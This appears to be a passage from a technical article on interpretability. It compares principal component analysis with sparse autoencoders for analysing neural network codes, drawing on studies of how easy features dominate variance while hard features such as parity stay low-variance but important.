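One experiment uses handwritten 1s and 2s, with seven entries per image. Each entry captured almost the same pattern in all ten runs, which ordinary autoencoders didn't achieve. The first entry separated the two digits almost perfectly, ranking a random 1 and a random 2 in the correct order 99.4% of the time. The second mainly described the slant of the 1s. Category seems to come before detail here, but it is also the largest visual difference, because the digits are centred and differ in many of the same pixels. The same is true of sex in aligned photographs of faces. Ordinary PCA on the digits' pixels already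 scored 97.9%.

The order was less useful in an experiment on diamonds. Schreiber and colleagues trained ODIN on 144,000 spectra of the light from a diamond sample as it warmed from 243 to 343 kelvin. They wanted to read the temperature from the spectra, so they didn't give it to the network. In all ten runs, the first entry followed the overall brightness and the second followed the temperature. ODIN had correctly ordered the entries by how much they helped to reconstruct a spectrum, but keeping only the first would have discarded the one most closely tied to the temperature.

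## What do the leading components leave out?

A network can depend on a feature that barely shows up in its leading components. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of an input, each through a separate output. The task required all the features equally, so its requirements could not explain any difference in how strongly a network represented them.

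### An easy feature and a hard one

Their simplest network receives a list of zeros and ones and answers two yes-or-no questions about it. The easy question is whether a particular entry is 1, and the hard one is whether four other entries add up to an odd number, a property called parity. Changing any one of the four reverses the parity answer, so no single entry helps predict it. The network's final layer computes both answers from the values of the 64 units in the last hidden layer. Those 64 values are comparable to a latent code, although no decoder turns them into an image.

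To measure how strongly the codes φ represent a feature f, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the mean code, found the linear prediction Wf that best matched the codes, and calculated

R² = 1 − E‖φ − Wf‖² / E‖φ‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. This is the share of the variance that one can predict from the feature alone.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that answered two questions, one easy and one hard, perfectly on new inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's codes, while the hard one explained only about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the codes formed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and the answer to the hard question made no visible difference.

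Lampinen and colleagues then truncated the codes to their leading components. With two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy question, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least four. When they instead removed the leading components and kept the rest, the network failed on the easy question sooner than on the hard one.

The hard feature's rank among the components also depended on what else the network had to learn. In plots of a network with one easy feature, the hard feature appeared on the third component. With two, three and four easy features, it appeared on the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the hard feature was the same each time. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that in a realistic network with hundreds of features, plots of the leading components would miss many of the complex features.

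Steering tests confirmed that the low-variance direction affects the output. The researchers took the difference between the typical codes for inputs with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to other codes. Moving along the hard feature's direction could reverse the hard answer for every test input, and it changed none of the easy answers unless the step was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers also took a smaller step than reversing the easy ones.

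The final layer can make up for the hard feature's smaller variance by giving it more weight, just as a decoder can undo a rescaling of its code. If the easy feature accounts for 50% of the variance and the hard one for 5%, the codes for the two easy answers are √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart as those for the two hard answers. Weighting the hard feature 3.2 times as heavily then gives both answers equal strength.

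### Why the variance is so uneven

The easy feature has more variance partly because the network learns it almost immediately, and its variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still had more.

A network can also compute the hard feature in more than one way. For two entries, it can compute "exactly one is 1" as "at least one is 1, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate steps of each method leave different patterns in the code. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant entries, not just by the final answer. With this broader measure, the gap disappeared completely when the network had learned the hard feature first, but a large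 gap remained when it had learned both features together.

In another experiment, some features were present in half of the inputs and others in only a tenth. The networks learned all of them, but the rarer ones explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a common feature influences training more often, so the network learns it earlier. Some of the difference comes from the frequencies alone, though, as in the uneven collections of animals and vehicles. Even if both features moved the codes equally far, the rarer one would have only 36% as much variance (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5).

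The bias towards easy features isn't universal. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when they used Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Earlier in training, the same networks favoured the easy feature, even after they had learned the hard one fairly well.

### Colour and shape

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic images of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance in the last layer that combines information from across the image. That fits the earlier results, because a single pixel of the object is enough to determine its colour. But shape explained the most variance in ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry information past some layers. ResNets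 still learned colour most easily and shape most slowly.

The researchers suggest that the shortcuts may favour properties that depend on a large area of the image. However, ResNets lost their preference for shape in a task with three objects, where the network had to report one object's colour, texture and shape, and whether the other two matched each other in each property. In both kinds of network, colour and texture now accounted for more variance than shape, and an object's own properties accounted for more than the comparisons.

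To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the task at a time. Reducing the ten classes of each property to two weakened the ResNets' preference for shape but didn't reverse it. Adding two objects that the network had to ignore reversed it. So whether shape or colour dominates a representation can depend on what else is in the picture, even when the network has to report the same properties. An object's colour isn't coarse in the way that its category or the image's layout is, so a representation that puts colour first needn't run from coarse to fine in either sense.

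### From classifiers to generators

These networks output labels, not images, so the exact shares of variance wouldn't carry over to a generator. An image decoder produces thousands of numbers instead of two, so many more directions of its code can affect the output. Some features of a picture are also more useful than others for reconstructing it, so a code may represent a small object weakly even if it is easy to recognise.

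But an image decoder can also amplify a small difference in the code, as the final layer did. For example, the DINOv2-B decoder is highly sensitive to low-variance directions, although those directions may not encode anything useful.

The weak representation of comparisons is a reason to check whether CLIP's embeddings record which colour belongs to which object. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that they don't do so explicitly, but the embeddings might record it with little variance, and DALL-E 2's decoder might make poor use of it. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball, then repeat the test on the leading and later components separately. If the probe succeeded only with the later ones, images decoded from 20 components would misrepresent what the embedding contains.

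### Simplified models and unfamiliar data

A truncated representation may look adequate because the test is too easy. In their bracket-matching experiments, Friedman and colleagues used strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. To choose a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which it does by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The researchers kept only the leading directions of these vectors, computed from 1,000 training strings.

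Four directions were enough for the simplified model on familiar bracket patterns but not on unfamiliar ones. The full model was right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in its training. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly on brackets at depths 11 and 12, where the full model often succeeded.

The leading directions seem to have preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer differences in depth. The coarse information was mostly enough for the familiar strings. In the yes-or-no network, by contrast, odd-or-even was the hard feature, and truncation removed it.

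Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They reduced the queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 in one part of the model at a time, and counted how often its predictions stayed the same when the full model was right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It fell most when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, where simplifying a single part cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. However, Java code with deeper nesting than in training caused no noticeable extra loss.

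The leading components may miss a direction for either of two reasons. It may matter only for inputs unlike the familiar data used to compute the components. Or it may be present in the familiar data but have too little variance to rank highly. Adding unfamiliar examples before computing the components would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

If the components of image codes are computed from ordinary photographs, a fair test of truncation would include diagrams, crowded scenes and unusual combinations of objects. The results for language models don't show how large the loss would be for images. Friedman and colleagues also note that they used small models and simplified only one part at a time.

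### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders that some researchers use instead of PCA learn a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, usually more than the code has numbers, and rebuild each code x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant vector and only a few of the zᵢ differ from zero. The directions needn't be at right angles, and each image can use a different handful of them. PCA truncation uses the same k directions for every image.

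*Position* (2025) notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction error if the encoder and decoder are both linear. A sparse autoencoder chooses which directions to use for each vector, and this choice is not linear, so it can do better with the same number of values per code. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the methods on language models, using 64 values per vector after setting aside the first principal component. In GPT-2, the next 64 components left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained, while a standard sparse autoencoder left 14%. Picking the 64 largest components separately for each vector left 36%, which closes nearly half of the gap between PCA and the sparse autoencoder. In Llama-3.1-8B, it closes only about a quarter.

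The comparison somewhat favors sparse autoencoders, because they also require storing which 64 features the values belong to, which is unnecessary with a fixed set of components. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for CLIP, between the same 16 components for all images and 16 features chosen for each image. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a sparse autoencoder that explains more than 90% of the variance in CLIP embeddings with 80% of its features at zero, and uses it to extract more than 120 concepts.

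Accuracy doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, tested this on galaxy images labelled by volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project. They used embeddings from two networks, one trained on the volunteers' labels and one trained to fill in hidden parts of images. For each component or feature, they found its strongest correlation with any label, then averaged these correlations.

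| Embeddings and method | Top 5 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, PCA | 0.618 | 0.176 |
| Trained on labels, sparse autoencoder | 0.402 | 0.296 |
| Trained to fill in images, PCA | 0.455 | 0.434 |
| Trained to fill in images, sparse autoencoder | 0.589 | 0.523 |

PCA did better only for the top five components of the network trained on labels. The first of these separates smooth galaxies from those with a disk or other features, with a correlation of about 0.87. That distinction is the first question in Galaxy Zoo's decision tree, so the component fits a category order well. But training a network on answers to that question would likely make the distinction prominent.

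In the other network, both methods responded mainly to flaws in the images, such as saturated stars. Flaws can cover many pixels, so a network that fills in missing parts of an image needs to represent the flaws, whether or not they matter to astronomers.

Wu and Walmsley couldn't identify the principal components after about the 30th. These components may still contain information about the labels. The study correlates them with the labels one at a time, and a label spread thinly over 20 components could have a low correlation with each and still be easy to predict from all 20 together.

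*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that rotating CLIP's principal components, so that each image depends strongly on only a few, gives directions with clearer meanings than the original components. Rotating a set of components within the space they span doesn't change how well the set reconstructs the codes, so PCA can find a useful set of directions even if the individual components are hard to interpret.

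### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that sparse autoencoders often split one visual concept among several features, so that the feature for grass, say, misses patches in the middle of a lawn. Ordinary training treats neighbouring patches as independent. When the researchers encouraged neighbours to share features, the features matched known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data. On real images, the method made the features more interpretable but reconstructed the activations less accurately, with most of the added error at high spatial frequencies.

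Adding more features doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the features they had matched to that attribute responded as expected. Larger autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2 matched the labels better on ordinary images, but their features tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed.

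It isn't clear how to score interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared standard measures for vision models with a score based on how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a description of it. The measures didn't correlate with one another or with that score. The paper does cite earlier work which found that sparse features in a language model mixed unrelated meanings less than principal components did, especially in early layers.

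A sparse autoencoder can also miss information that the code contains. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example of each method's weakness. The tenth principal component combined two properties of the detector signals that the sparse autoencoder separated. But no single sparse feature passed the researchers' tests for errors in a particle's estimated direction, although a linear probe could predict those errors, ranking a random pair of cases correctly 92.5% of the time.

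Lampinen and colleagues give a reason to expect such omissions. Like PCA, sparse autoencoders learn by reducing squared error, and capturing a low-variance feature reduces that error only slightly. Switching from PCA to a sparse autoencoder may therefore separate the high-variance features better without revealing the low-variance ones.

### What one can infer from leading components

PCA remains useful despite these limitations, partly because it takes little compute and its results are reproducible. For codes of 512 numbers, the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, regardless of the number of images. Anyone who analyses the same codes gets the same components, apart from their signs and any ties in variance. A sparse autoencoder requires training, and its features can change from one run to another.

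PCA is also a sound way to compress codes when they must all use the same k directions and squared error is the right measure of loss. DALL-E 2's autoregressive prior used it for this purpose. The components often work as editing controls too, as in *GANSpace*. Skierś and colleagues offer both PCA and a sparse autoencoder for finding controls in diffusion models, and recommend the sparse autoencoder for finding more interpretable controls.

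The leading components give a first view of what varies most in a given collection. Even Mencattini and colleagues, who study sparse autoencoders, use PCA for this. They colour the patches of an image by its leading components, which reveals coherent regions.

The survey doesn't rank features by importance. In the yes-or-no network, the hard feature had a tenth of the easy one's variance but mattered as much. Giving all components equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. The final layer has only two outputs, so at least 62 of the 64 directions have no effect on the answers, and the two useful ones would be hard to find among them. Lampinen and colleagues make this point in the 2025 paper and also warn that steering tests can't make up for a biased search, since researchers usually test the directions that PCA or a similar method has already found.

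A feature may be present even if no leading component reflects it. It may be in a later component, or it may not vary across the collection. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a dog's head, which PCA might not pick out as important for the class "dog" if every picture shows one. A feature common to all the images is part of the mean code, so it can appear in every decoded picture without belonging to any component.

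A component needn't stand for one concept either, even if its variance is clearly different from the others'. Suppose two concepts vary independently and have the same variance σ², but their directions u₁ and u₂ are 60 degrees apart. The covariance matrix is then

C = σ²(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ).

The covariance matrix's leading eigenvectors point along u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, with eigenvalues 1.5σ² and 0.5σ². Both components mix the two concepts equally, even though the first has three times the variance of the second, so the mixing isn't caused by tied eigenvalues. A sparse autoencoder could in principle recover u₁ and u₂, because its directions don't have to be at right angles.

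To find out where a particular attribute lies, one can measure it directly with pairs of images like those of Klotz and colleagues. If x and x′ are the codes of two images that differ only in that attribute, the share of the difference within the first k components is

r(k) = ‖Vₖᵀ(x′ − x)‖² / ‖x′ − x‖².

Suppose r(20) averages 0.6 over many pairs that differ in the kind of animal, and 0.1 over many pairs that differ in the pattern of the animal's fur. The first 20 components would then hold most of the difference between animals but only a tenth of the difference between patterns. Decoding the truncated codes would show whether that tenth is enough for the generator to draw the right pattern.
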